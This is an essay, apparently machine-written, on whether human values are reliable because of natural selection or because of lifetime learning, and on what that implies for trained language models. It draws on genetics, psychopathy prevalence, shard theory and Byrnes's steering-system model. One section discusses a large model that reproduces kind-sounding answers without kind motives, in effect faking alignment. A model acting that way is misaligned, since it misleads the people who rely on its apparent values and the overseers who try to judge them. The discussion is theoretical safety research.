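# How much of the reliability of human values comes from selection filters that trained AI models lack

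## The question and the biology behind it

Value reliability is how often a process that forms minds produces the usual social motives, such as concern for others, guilt and a wish to be trusted, and how well those motives hold when something disturbs them. Human development and AI training are both such processes, but only human development has been shaped by natural selection. Since long before there were people, natural selection has been removing gene variants whose carriers left fewer descendants. It is a selection filter, meaning a process that removes failed variants from a population, so that those that remain are better than those produced. If this filter accounts for most of the reliability of human values, the human case is poor evidence that a trained model will turn out well. The human case is more encouraging if most of that reliability comes from how people learn, since models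 learn too.

### What needs explaining

People differ in both their genes and their upbringing. A person's DNA differs from the standard reference sequence at 4.1 to 5.0 million positions, according to the 1000 Genomes Project figures in *A survey of genome-wide association studies, polygenic scores and UK Biobank*. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar readiness to help among 336 children aged four to nine who were being raised in very different ways. The children came from a German town, settled foragers in Namibia and Argentina, herders and farmers in Kenya, and farmers in Bolivia. Some do heavy chores and others almost none. The German children nearly always have an adult nearby, while the rest regularly spend time in children-only groups.

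Children from six groups each watched a partner of the same age struggle with a puzzle box that they already knew how to open. The estimated chance of helping ranged from 75% among the Kikuyu of Kenya to 88% among the Quechua of Bolivia. When the partner had spilled some marbles and could easily pick them up alone, the range was wider, from 45% to 76%. In all six groups, older children helped less with the marbles than younger ones, while help with the box stayed roughly steady. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* reports similar behaviour among adults in video recordings from eight cultures on five continents. People very often ask each other for small favours, such as passing a utensil, and mostly get them. Those who decline normally give a reason.

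All of this help required little of the helper. The paper on small favours also notes that the sharing of resources varies across cultures, particularly when the stakes are high and the parties anonymous. Observers also have to infer the motive for helping. Zeidler and colleagues cite earlier work that tied toddlers' helping to empathic concern in Germany and more to obedience in India. The observation to explain is therefore only that, in ordinary conditions, most people in very different places come to treat those around them with some care, and probably feel some.

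Some people develop psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness and a lack of remorse. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults, none of them drawn from prisons or clinics, and estimated the prevalence at 4.5%. The figure was 1.2% with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the interview-based rating that most forensic psychologists treat as the standard. Psychopathy seems to be continuous with normal personality rather than a separate type, so the rate depends a good deal on the cutoff, and "a few in a hundred" is about as precise as an estimate can be.

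### Three kinds of reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and each needs its own measurement.

Agreement between individuals is the share of a population that ends up with the usual motives. The psychopathy figures are a crude estimate of the share that doesn't.

Stability across environments is whether an individual would have acquired those motives with a different upbringing. The helping experiment is an imperfect test of this, because children from six populations differ in their genes as well as their surroundings. Studies of adoptees, or of identical twins raised apart, are a better test.

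Stability within one person concerns whether someone who already has the motives keeps them through hunger, fear, exhaustion or brain damage, so the comparison is between the same person before and after.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. People in a population might agree closely only because they grew up in similar conditions, and their values might diverge once those conditions changed. A person might also have ordinary affections despite a harsh childhood, then lose them after a head injury at forty.

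### Four causes that look alike

Suppose all the beans in a gardener's row stand straight. The gardener may have pulled up every crooked seedling, the variety may grow straight even in stony ground, the shoots may bend and then turn back towards the light, or canes and string may hold them up. The row looks the same in every case, so we can find out which explanation is right only by intervening, such as by planting the beans in worse soil or removing the string.

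A filter, such as pulling up faulty seedlings, works on a population and does nothing for the individual that carries the fault. A buffer absorbs a disturbance before it becomes a failure, as when a seedling grows straight in stony ground. A learning rule changes the learner in response to feedback after something goes wrong. A seedling turning back towards the light is an analogy for this, and a child who grabs a toy, sees another child cry and is gentler next time has learned this way. Because a learning rule needs feedback, it depends on its surroundings in a way that a filter on genes does not.

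Social sanctions, which include gossip, punishment and law, can change what people do without changing what they want. They are the hardest of the four to tell from real concern, because both produce the same good conduct as long as somebody is watching. How people share varies more when they are anonymous, which would fit the idea that sanctions produce some of this good conduct, though cultures may also differ in what they think people owe to strangers.

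Natural selection is unusual among the four because it can produce the other three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes how many rounds of selection, each making a slight improvement, may turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye. The same process could produce a well-buffered brain, a learning rule that picks up other people's distress, or a readiness to punish cheats. But the entry also distinguishes showing that something is explicable from explaining it. Showing that selection could have built a tendency to learn kindness does not show that it did, since the tendency could be a by-product of something else.

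Selection may therefore have made human values reliable, may still be keeping them reliable, or both, and it is easy to mistake an argument for one of these roles for an argument for the other.

### What "how much" means

We can define a cause's contribution as how much the failure rate would rise if that cause disappeared and the others stayed in place.

For selection, the definition must specify when the filter stops. If it stopped today and everything it has built stayed the same, the next generation would carry its own new mutations plus whatever older ones selection would have removed. The damage would grow from there at a pace that depends on the balance of mutation and selection. If the filter had never operated, there would be no brains whose failure rate anyone could measure. Selection can therefore explain all of the reliability or very little of it, depending on the date chosen.

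Even with the date settled, the shares need not add up to 100%. In an invented example, 200 of every 1,000 children would grow up without ordinary social motives if nothing intervened. A buffer in early development prevents this in nine in ten of the children at risk. Learning acts independently of the buffer and also prevents it in nine in ten of the at-risk children it reaches.

| Causes at work | Failures per 1,000 children |
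|---|---|
| Buffer and learning | 2 |
| Learning only | 20 |
| Buffer only | 20 |
| Neither | 200 |

The buffer and learning together prevent 198 failures. Removing either one alone causes 18 more failures, or 9% of the total, so 82% of the benefit seems to come from neither. But if we start with neither cause and add one, it prevents 180 failures, or 91% of the total, and the two shares add up to 182%. Both calculations are correct. Each cause backs up the other, so removing one has little effect while the other is still there.

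Causes can also depend on each other. If learning worked only in children with an inborn interest in faces and voices, losing either the interest or the learning would bring back all 198 failures, so each would get credit for 100%.

In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) describes a traveller who cannot get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone would leave the traveller stuck, so by a one-at-a-time test neither obstacle matters, which is absurd. Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to describe the most plausible course of events in which the traveller does arrive and see what had to change. Both obstacles then count. Analyses of failure rates should therefore consider what happens when causes are removed together as well as singly,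 and should distrust any argument that dismisses a cause because removing it alone changed nothing.

Birch rejects Elliott Sober's argument that selection cannot explain why a particular individual has the traits it has. Sober reasoned that under a different selection regime, that individual would have had the same traits or would never have existed. This report's question does not depend on who is right. Both sides accept that selection can explain how common a trait is in a population, and a failure rate is a fact about how common a trait is.

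### Variants, mutation and selection

A gene variant is a version of a stretch of DNA that differs from the version other people carry. New variants arise by mutation, mostly as copying errors. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, sequenced a family of 28 with five different technologies and estimated 98 to 206 new mutations per child, about 75 of them changes to a single letter of DNA. Roughly four in five of the small inherited mutations came from the father, and older fathers passed on more. Every child has some new mutations, though the range comes from one family and may not hold for everybody.

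Most mutations do harm or make no difference because they are random changes to something that already works, as Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro (2023) explain in *The evolution of personality disorders*. On average, carriers of a harmful mutation die sooner or have fewer children, so the variant becomes rarer, a process geneticists call purifying selection.

The effect of selection is visible in large catalogues of human DNA. In *The mutational constraint spectrum quantified from variation in 141,456 humans*, Karczewski, Francioli and colleagues (2020) examined a type of single-letter mutation so frequent that nearly every possible instance should appear in a sample of that size. They observed 84.9% of the possible variants that left the protein unchanged, but 52% of those that cut it short. Selection had removed many of the missing ones. The typical gene had 48% of the disabling variants expected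 from mutation alone, and the most sensitive tenth of genes had about 6%.

People have two copies of most genes, and one working copy is often enough. When it is, a broken copy does the carrier little harm, and selection hardly acts on it. Zug and Uller (2022), in *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits*, point out that many of the genes that switch other genes on and off during brain development need both copies. Losing one disrupts development, so selection acts on the variant as soon as it appears. They link such losses to intellectual disability, autism and schizophrenia. None of these conditions amounts to a lack of concern for other people, so strong selection against them is good evidence of how human brains are maintained, but only indirect evidence of how human values are.

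Another limit is that purifying selection acts on the number of descendants, so it favors kindness only where unkindness reduces that number. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro report that personality disorders bring no significant reproductive disadvantage overall, and they suggest that some callous, opportunistic traits persist because they have led to more mates or children. If so, the filter is weak against the very traits it would need to remove to explain why human values are reliable.

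### Buffering and heritability

Canalization, or buffering, is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance. The MR Dictionary, a glossary for genetic epidemiologists, describes compensating processes that reduce the effect of a disruption. In its hypothetical example, fetuses with gene variants that raise their glucose levels develop other ways of lowering those levels. It adds that canalization cannot be measured directly, which is why the better evidence comes from experiments that deliberately disturb development. Buffering and selection also interfere with each other. A variant whose effect is buffered does not harm its carrier, so selection does not remove it from the population.

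Heritability, the term most likely to mislead, is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro cite heritability figures of up to 45% for personality disorders, which 9–12% of people have. The 45% does not measure the extent to which genes are responsible for a sound personality.

A trait can be under tight genetic control and still have low heritability, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. Genes build legs, for example, and nearly everyone has two. Most people with fewer lost a leg to accident or disease, so the heritability of leg number is low. If purifying selection worked perfectly, it would remove every variant that disturbed a trait, and the trait's heritability would fall to zero. Heritability also depends on the population and when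 it is measured. If all children had the same upbringing, heritability would rise even though their genes hadn't changed. Heritability studies can therefore help explain why some people lack ordinary social motives, but not why most people have them.

### How a language model gets its conduct

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which start at random values. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, kind or vicious. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant or agent, using gradient descent on examples of good answers and on scores that people, other models or automatic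 checks give to the model's attempts. A random seed is the number that sets the random parts of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed are the nearest thing in AI to identical twins raised in one household, and comparing many such runs measures how much individuals agree.

Gradient descent is a learning rule that repeatedly corrects one model, whereas a filter would discard the failures among many models. Developers also abandon bad runs and choose between versions, which is a kind of filter. The essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence) stresses the difference between evolution and gradient descent. It argues that evolution could influence human values only indirectly, through a genome with far fewer parameters than a brain, while gradient descent acts directly on a model's cognition,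 much as learning acts on a person's. On that argument, a training run should be compared to a childhood. But a child starts with a brain and a learning rule shaped by a long history of selection, while a model starts with random numbers in a design that engineers chose.

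## The view that natural selection made human values dependable

People who hold this view attribute the reliability of human values mainly to what a child inherits. They think selection built the machinery behind concern, guilt and loyalty, spread it to nearly everybody, and still removes the mutations that break it. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) supply the general premise in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, where they argue that order decays and that natural selection is the only known natural process that builds working order into organisms or offsets the decay. If so, selection played some part in producing any complex, useful psychological trait found in almost everyone. It is harder to settle whether concern for other people is such a trait or only a by-product of one.

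### Why complex designs must be nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, try to explain how people can differ at so many places in their DNA and still share one psychology. They begin with how the parts of a complex mechanism depend on each other. A car can run with a radiator hose of any colour, but a radical change to one part of the engine will stop it unless the other parts change to match. The same is true of organs, and they think it is true of many mental mechanisms, including those people use to cooperate. Building such a mechanism takes hundreds or thousands of genes.

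Sexual reproduction makes it difficult to pass on a design that depends on many genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose a design needs ten gene variants, all inherited independently, and half the population carries each one. About 1 person in 1,000 (0.5^10) would then have all ten. Someone with a single copy of each would pass the full set to only about 1 child in 1,000. If 99% of people carried each variant instead, about 90% would have the whole design.

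| Share of people carrying each variant | Whole design, 10 variants needed | Whole design, 100 variants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically nobody |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The more parts a design has, the closer to universal each part must be. Mutation keeps breaking genes, so something has to keep removing the broken copies. This argument therefore covers the upkeep of a design as well as its origin.

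Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, makes the same point with six genes at 10% frequency each, which occur together in one person in a million. He also explains how such designs evolve. A gene that helps only alongside another gene brings little advantage until the other is nearly universal, so a design evolves one gene at a time, with each new gene depending on ones that almost everyone already has. A commenter objected that the new gene can spread when the other is at only 20%, provided it does no harm alone. That is true of a pair, but if a design has ten genes and nine of them are at 20%, the tenth helps only the 1 person in 2 million who has the other nine. The earlier genes therefore have to be common, though "nearly universal" slightly overstates the requirement.

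Human bodies fit the argument well. Stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity, but everyone has one and it connects to the same organs. Nearly all the genes for building either sex are present in everybody, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between the two. Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of the remaining genetic variety to parasites, which adapt to whichever proteins are common and so give an advantage to people with rare ones. They compare this variety to three houses built of wood, brick and stone. Termites can eat only the wooden one, but all three have the same floor plan.

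Tooby and Cosmides use sexual jealousy as their detailed example of a mental mechanism, and they think a person is about as likely to lack it as to lack a pancreas. If concern for others were the same kind of mechanism, its absence should be just as rare, yet a few people in a hundred score as psychopathic. The best reply is that these people have the mechanism, but at an unusually low setting. Tooby and Cosmides describe aggression in a similar way, as a mechanism everyone has but which some people inherit with a lower threshold. The low-setting reply fits the evidence that psychopathy differs from normal personality by degree. But it also weakens the view considerably, because a universal mechanism whose settings can vary that much doesn't guarantee the usual motives.

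The settings can also depend on upbringing. Tooby and Cosmides expect well-designed mechanisms to respond to local conditions, so that a person becomes aggressive where others exploit passiveness and peaceful where aggression brings punishment. The same inherited design would then produce rather different people in different places. The argument also doesn't rule out recent genetic change. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) describes Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's argument that 50,000 years is probably too short for a new complex adaptation to evolve, but that small adaptations can spread quickly and have strong effects. The arithmetic is therefore much better evidence for near-universal mechanisms than for near-universal values.

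### Real friendship from a small genome

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, that natural selection often made people actually care rather than just pretend to. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and a whole brain has to grow from it. A handful of genes can bias how some circuits form, but there is no room to list what to do in every social situation.

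Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. An organism that likes its friends takes far fewer instructions to build than one that fakes friendship, because the faker has to know who is watching, what they will find out later and when a betrayal is worth the risk. Our ancestors also had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Selection therefore sometimes produced people who really do care about honesty, though Yudkowsky and Soares stress that it didn't always.

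Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts every parameter directly. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the human genome. A model that large can store a huge number of conversational patterns, including what a kind person would say in each situation, without having a kind motive that produces them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to predicting what drunk people will say, which doesn't require getting drunk.

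The size of the genome has been measured, and gradient descent works by changing every parameter. The steps connecting these facts to the conclusion are less secure. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that real friendship was the simpler design and that selection favours simple designs much more sharply than gradient descent does, but they offer no experiment for either claim. They grant that gradient descent also has some bias towards simplicity. They only "suspect" that the difference between optimising a genome and optimising every parameter matters here, and they describe biologists as still exploring guesses about how human social feelings evolved. Soares's earlier essay *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) has a similar weakness. He writes that niceness "presumably" helped our ancestors reproduce by making them better at forming alliances. One reader replied that nobody knows how people became better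 at forming alliances, and that parts of niceness may have been the means.

Comparing a genome to a model's parameters has another problem. An adult's values depend on a brain with tens of trillions of connections, many of which change with experience. A brain that size can easily store strategies for lying, and con artists have evidently learned some. The small genome may explain why people start out with real affection for their friends, but it doesn't explain why learning fails to replace that affection with something more advantageous.

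### A slow process that corrects a fast learner

The essayist Gwern has an account that could fill this gap. One example in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* is a business whose owner gets no feedback except whether it goes bankrupt. That single result can't show the owner which of millions of decisions was the mistake. Evolution gets by on this kind of feedback by trying many versions and losing the bad ones. This is very slow, but it relies on real failure rather than an estimate of it. A brain learns much faster because it uses richer signals, such as taste, praise and its own predictions. Those signals can be wrong, and a fast learner with a wrong signal gets better at the wrong thing. In Gwern's account, a slow outer process (death for animals, bankruptcy for firms) limits how far a fast inner learner can go astray.

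Engineers have combined gradient descent with selection among many versions of a system. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Each agent learned quickly, by gradient descent, from the points it earned during a match. But an agent can earn many points while its team loses, so the researchers added a slower process that compared agents by their wins and replaced weak ones with altered copies of better ones. This process also changed how much each agent valued different events in the game.

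Gwern thinks pain serves as the outer process within a single life. To do this, pain has to be unpleasant as well as felt. Some patients given morphine report that their pain is just as intense but no longer bothers them. People with pain asymbolia, who feel pain without finding it unpleasant, can maim or kill themselves. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years on gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure, to warn patients with leprosy or diabetes who had lost the feeling in their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was a nuisance and carrying on brought an immediate benefit. Brand's team then added electric shocks, but some patients switched the system off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterward.

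On Gwern's account, pain protects the rest of us because it hurts and we can't turn it off. We can overrule it for a good enough reason, such as getting vaccinated, but it still counts against the plan. Gwern doesn't extend the idea to social motives, but guilt and loneliness hurt too, and few people can get rid of them by deciding that a betrayal would be profitable. If selection made these feelings hard to switch off, it would have protected them from learning that might otherwise wear them away. This is a guess, and it needs evidence from people who had strong incentives to stop feeling guilty.

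Pain can save the person who feels it, but death can improve only later generations, and only if traits are copied faithfully. Companies vary and go bankrupt, but Gwern argues that the average company is hardly more efficient than its predecessor of 50 years ago, new technology aside, because a firm can't reproduce whatever made it good. Gwern is just as sceptical about selection among cultures, because they seldom die out and their practices change so quickly that selection would mostly remove new errors and improve little. If this is right, selection among whole societies is unlikely to be the filter that keeps people decent, though individuals may still learn a great deal from the society they grow up in.

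### Other species went through the same filter

Male lions routinely kill cubs fathered by other males, as do males of many other species, including some primates. Selection has worked on lions for as long as it has on us, so if it makes motives dependable, it has presumably made the motive to kill cubs dependable too. Anyone who argues that selection made human kindness dependable would also have to explain why our kinder ancestors left more descendants.

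In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest how natural selection led people to care about one another, though they label much of the account guesswork. Early humans needed to predict one another, and they evolved a way to do it by running their own brains as if they were somebody else. Some of the simulated feeling carries over, so people wince when they see another person drop a rock on their own toe. Friendship grew from the need for allies. Because evolution was taking shortcuts with brains that couldn't yet reason everything out, the feelings for friends, partners and family blurred into a general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares call part of this a "decent guess" and expect the true history to be more complicated. They also give culture a large role. In their reading of history, the belief that God made all people equal helped to end most slavery, and they doubt that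 humanity would have reached that result whatever course history took.

*Niceness is unnatural* concludes that evolution would almost certainly not produce the same result if it started again from something like a jellyfish, though nobody can run that experiment. One reader objected that nice behaviour appears often and reliably in nature, and suggested that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural". Care for offspring is widespread among mammals and birds, but goodwill towards strangers is more plausibly an accident of our own history.

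Yudkowsky and Soares therefore support only half the view. They agree that selection gave people real social feelings, and that gradient descent lacks what made this possible. But they don't regard the result as especially dependable. They point out that people differ a great deal in their values, which an engineer who wanted a species to pursue one particular outcome would see as a bad sign.

### Fitness measures selection and is not its goal

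Some writers go further and argue that evolution failed to make humans want to spread their genes. Evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, they say, yet humans invented contraception, so we shouldn't expect an AI to want what its developers trained it for. Kaj Sotala thinks this argument mistakes a measure of selection strength for the target of selection. His essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) illustrates this with moths.

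A breeder who prefers pale moths has 100 moths, and 60% of the copies of their colour gene are the pale version. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two pale copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one pale and one dark copy and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If every breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing by the 120 pale and 80 dark copies at the start gives a fitness of 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark. These values reflect how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness. The values would be the same if hungry birds, rather than a breeder, determined which moths bred.

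Selection can also reverse direction. Dark moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that selection gave people many separate desires, including for sex, children and children's safety, and that people still have them. He takes this as weak evidence that trained motives can last.

Sotala's account of parenthood shows how much behavior can vary while a motive lasts. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, usually because the mother was not yet in a settled relationship. Sotala uses such cases to argue that people limited their families long before modern contraception. The cases also show that other concerns have always competed with love of children, the social motive most obviously linked to reproduction, and have sometimes outweighed it.

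A commenter on Sotala's essay objected that a drive can stay the same while the actions it leads to change completely. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are old, but the eradication of smallpox was unlike anything our ancestors had done. Sotala accepted that a motive can outlive its original purpose. He rejected the stronger claim that human history shows a catastrophic change of values, because people from long ago would still understand why we hate disease. Soares had already agreed, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), that evolution can't want anything, but said that this doesn't improve the outlook for AI.

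Sotala's point helps the view because people's indifference to their genes is no longer evidence that selection fails to produce lasting motives. But it also weakens the view. If selection favours whatever works at the moment, it gives kindness no permanent protection, and selection could begin to act against it if people's way of life changed.

### What the genes should look like

Psychiatric geneticists can test one prediction of this view. If social motives depend on complex inherited mechanisms, and people who lack those motives leave fewer descendants, then gene variants that disrupt the motives should be rare, recent and harmful to their carriers.

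How long a harmful variant lasts depends on how much it reduces the number of children its carriers have. If carriers have 20% fewer children than other people, only about 11% of the copies will be left after ten generations. Variants that harmful should mostly be new, and many should be de novo mutations, which are present in a child but in neither parent. If carriers have just 1% fewer children, 90% of the copies will remain after ten generations and 37% after a hundred, or about 2,500 years. Mildly harmful variants can therefore be old and fairly common. Tooby and Cosmides expect everyone to carry some harmful variants that selection is still removing, and expect the least genetic variety in the traits that matter most for reproduction.

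Two exceptions make the prediction harder to test. First, a trait can be nearly universal because it is a by-product of something selection favoured, as the whiteness of bones is a by-product of selection for strength. If empathy is likewise a by-product of the ability to predict other people, nearly everyone would have it. Second, a mutation that removed the distress at other people's pain but left the predictions intact might not harm its carrier. Selection wouldn't remove such a variant, and it could become common by chance.

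The other exception is a trait that helps its carriers only while it is rare. Cheats may do well when most people cooperate but badly when cheats are common, so selection can keep a small number of them indefinitely. Tooby and Cosmides doubt that a large set of genes could specify such a strategy, because reproduction would keep breaking up the set, but they allow that a single genetic switch might. Such a variant would be uncommon, like a harmful mutation, but it could be thousands of years old, and its carriers would have as many children as anyone else.

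## The view that learning within a lifetime makes them dependable

On this view, a child inherits a way of learning and a fairly short list of things that feel good or bad, and experience turns these into values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed the best-known version, shard theory, in 2022. About 130 million children are born each year, each with different genes and some new mutations, and most of them come to care about the people around them. Turner thinks that anyone who wants to give an AI good values should study how this happens, because humans are the only known general intelligences with values.

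Turner imagines an alien who has grown computers out of protein, some of which ended up with human values. Turner argues that researchers would set aside their other work to find out how the alien did it, and that children are such computers, which researchers can already study. Pope and Turner accept that natural selection produced the human learning process, but Turner complains that people settle for the answer "because selection pressure" and don't ask how the process works.

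### How a smile becomes a friendship

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. Most of its circuits start more or less random and acquire their functions through learning. The brain keeps predicting what it will sense next and learns from its errors. It also learns by reinforcement, so thoughts and actions just before a reward become more likely in similar situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates reinforcement with a friend's smile.

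Suppose a boy tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile activates the boy's reward circuits, and his brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend and thinking of the joke. This step, called credit assignment, also strengthens similar thoughts. After many such exchanges, the boy has a learned tendency to seek out his friend and please him. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations.

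Meanwhile, predictive learning has given the boy a concept of his friend as someone with feelings. When he considers telling the friend's secret, he can foresee the hurt, and the friendship shard counts against the plan even though nobody has rewarded him for keeping that secret. Other shards may favour the plan, and Pope and Turner picture the shards as bidding for and against it, though they think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Filan (2023) and Pope discussed in an interview whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly pursue one aim or have many desires tied to particular situations, and shard theory makes the second more likely.

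The boy now wants his friend's company, not just the feeling of reward. Shard theorists use this distinction to explain why so few people want electrodes in their brains. Some rats with a well-placed electrode pressed a lever to stimulate themselves until they were exhausted, and ignored food even when they were starving. People who hear about this can predict the pleasure, but they already have friends, plans and children they would lose. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and persistent critic of the theory, replies that many people become addicted to drugs such as fentanyl. A theory of dependable motives has to explain why a strong new reward overrides some people's attachments but not others'.

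Learning within a lifetime is also much faster than selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation go through many billions of learning steps and then die, and nearly everything they learned is lost. Selection then shifts the balance of traits slightly. Most of the detail in an adult's values must therefore come from learning, but this doesn't show that learning made those values similar from person to person.

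The essay *Shard theory*, which checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, notes that dogs are fairly intelligent and have most of the same brain parts as people, yet a dog with a child's experiences would end up with quite different values. The inherited part must therefore have a large effect on values, even if it is simple. The essay also finds that shard theory describes conditioning well but neglects other kinds of learning. Children imitate from infancy, and much of what guides people's long-term plans comes from what others have told or shown them. Conscious plans can also override a habit, as when someone reaching for a juice carton remembers that it belongs to a colleague and stops.

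### Why genes can't easily point to an idea

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes probably can't build a circuit that notices when we think about our families and makes the thought pleasant. An engineer who wants an AI to value trees faces the same difficulty. The AI will develop some concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict which parts of the network will hold it or in what form, so the engineer can't write a program in advance that counts the trees the AI is thinking about.

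A child's concept of death is just as hard to locate in advance. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Nerve cells in the eyes have predictable positions, so genes can connect a circuit to them, and Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces. He rules out inborn circuits that respond only when a person thinks about death, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. So if people nearly always come to care about others, something simpler than a detector for thoughts about others must start the process.

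The problem might be avoided if everybody's concept of a person formed in roughly the same place in the brain. Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet blind people care about others. This is a good argument against a fixed location but a weaker one against other ways of finding the concept. One reader suggested that genes could in effect encode a few examples of a thing, and the grown brain could find the cells that respond most strongly to them.

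Another reader pointed out that the brain's old control circuits came before the cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of our learning. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, such as a racing heart, and the old circuits control many of these signals. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to set off an old fear response. Concepts that matter for survival would be connected to the old circuits from the start, without any need to find them. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

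The question is unsettled, and Turner has changed his own estimate several times. He first put the chance that genes can reach several such concepts at under 4%, raised it to 8% after talking with another researcher, and cut it to 3% in August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after researchers found a way to choose which parts of a neural network learn particular things. If genes can do something similar, selection could have shaped particular values much more directly than shard theory supposes.

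### Byrnes's steering system

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make human-like AI safe, developed much of the neuroscience behind shard theory. He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex. Genes lay out the cortex's large-scale wiring, but it has to learn its contents. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely inborn and supplies rewards, such as pleasure in eating when hungry, and penalties, such as pain.

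Byrnes objects to the word "crude", which Pope and Turner use for the inborn reward circuits. He guesses that describing these circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Genes probably affect what people find beautiful or whom they find good company, though there is no gene for liking a particular river or neighbour.

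In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) attributes much of human social life to a single circuit in the steering system. The circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy.

| The other person is | Reward from how they are doing | Reward from how they feel about you |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy: their happiness feels good | Approval: their good opinion feels good |
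| An enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: their annoyance feels good |

Byrnes thinks approval does the most to keep people decent. People enjoy it when friends and those they admire think well of them, and they get a weaker form of that pleasure just from imagining it. He suggests that a typical person imagines such approval perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and that we call the resulting pleasure pride. Someone saving for a car gives up money now but starts feeling proud at once, which helps them keep saving until they can buy it.

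This would also explain why many people behave well when nobody can see them. A person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may still feel anxious, even though they know it can't get out. Similarly, someone who is certain they won't be caught may still wince at the thought of a friend's disapproval. Byrnes claims only that this has some effect, at least in the short term, and he expects people to break more rules once they are confident of getting away with it.

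The drive for approval makes people care about the opinions of those they admire, whatever those opinions are. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and that the norms they pick up can favour honesty or ruthlessness. The drive makes people within a community agree with each other, but they could agree on something terrible. Sympathy doesn't guarantee kindness either, because in Byrnes's account the circuit rewards cruelty once the other person counts as an enemy. His version therefore explains why most people have social motives much better than it explains why those motives are good.

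Others explain the power of approval with fewer inborn mechanisms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval has acted as a reward and disapproval as a punishment since early in human history, and that both have spread norms from person to person. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the idea that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for following rules, and puts more weight on cultural evolution. If Heyes is right, there are fewer specialised mechanisms for harmful mutations to damage, but more depends on the society in which a child grows up.

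Byrnes's circuit is also still a hypothesis. He says no one has yet identified the cells that would mark another person as friend or enemy, and he suspects they are among hundreds of little-studied groups in the hypothalamus. He reasons by analogy with hunger, where one group of cells is active in hungry animals, a neighbouring group is active in full ones, and each inhibits the other.

### When approval feels like nothing

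Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain psychopathy. He proposes that bodily arousal, such as the jolt most people feel when they make eye contact, multiplies the strength of every social reward. In people whose arousal is very low, sympathy and approval would hardly register, while hunger and other desires would keep their normal strength. Such a person could learn as well as anyone else but would have much less reason to learn to be kind.

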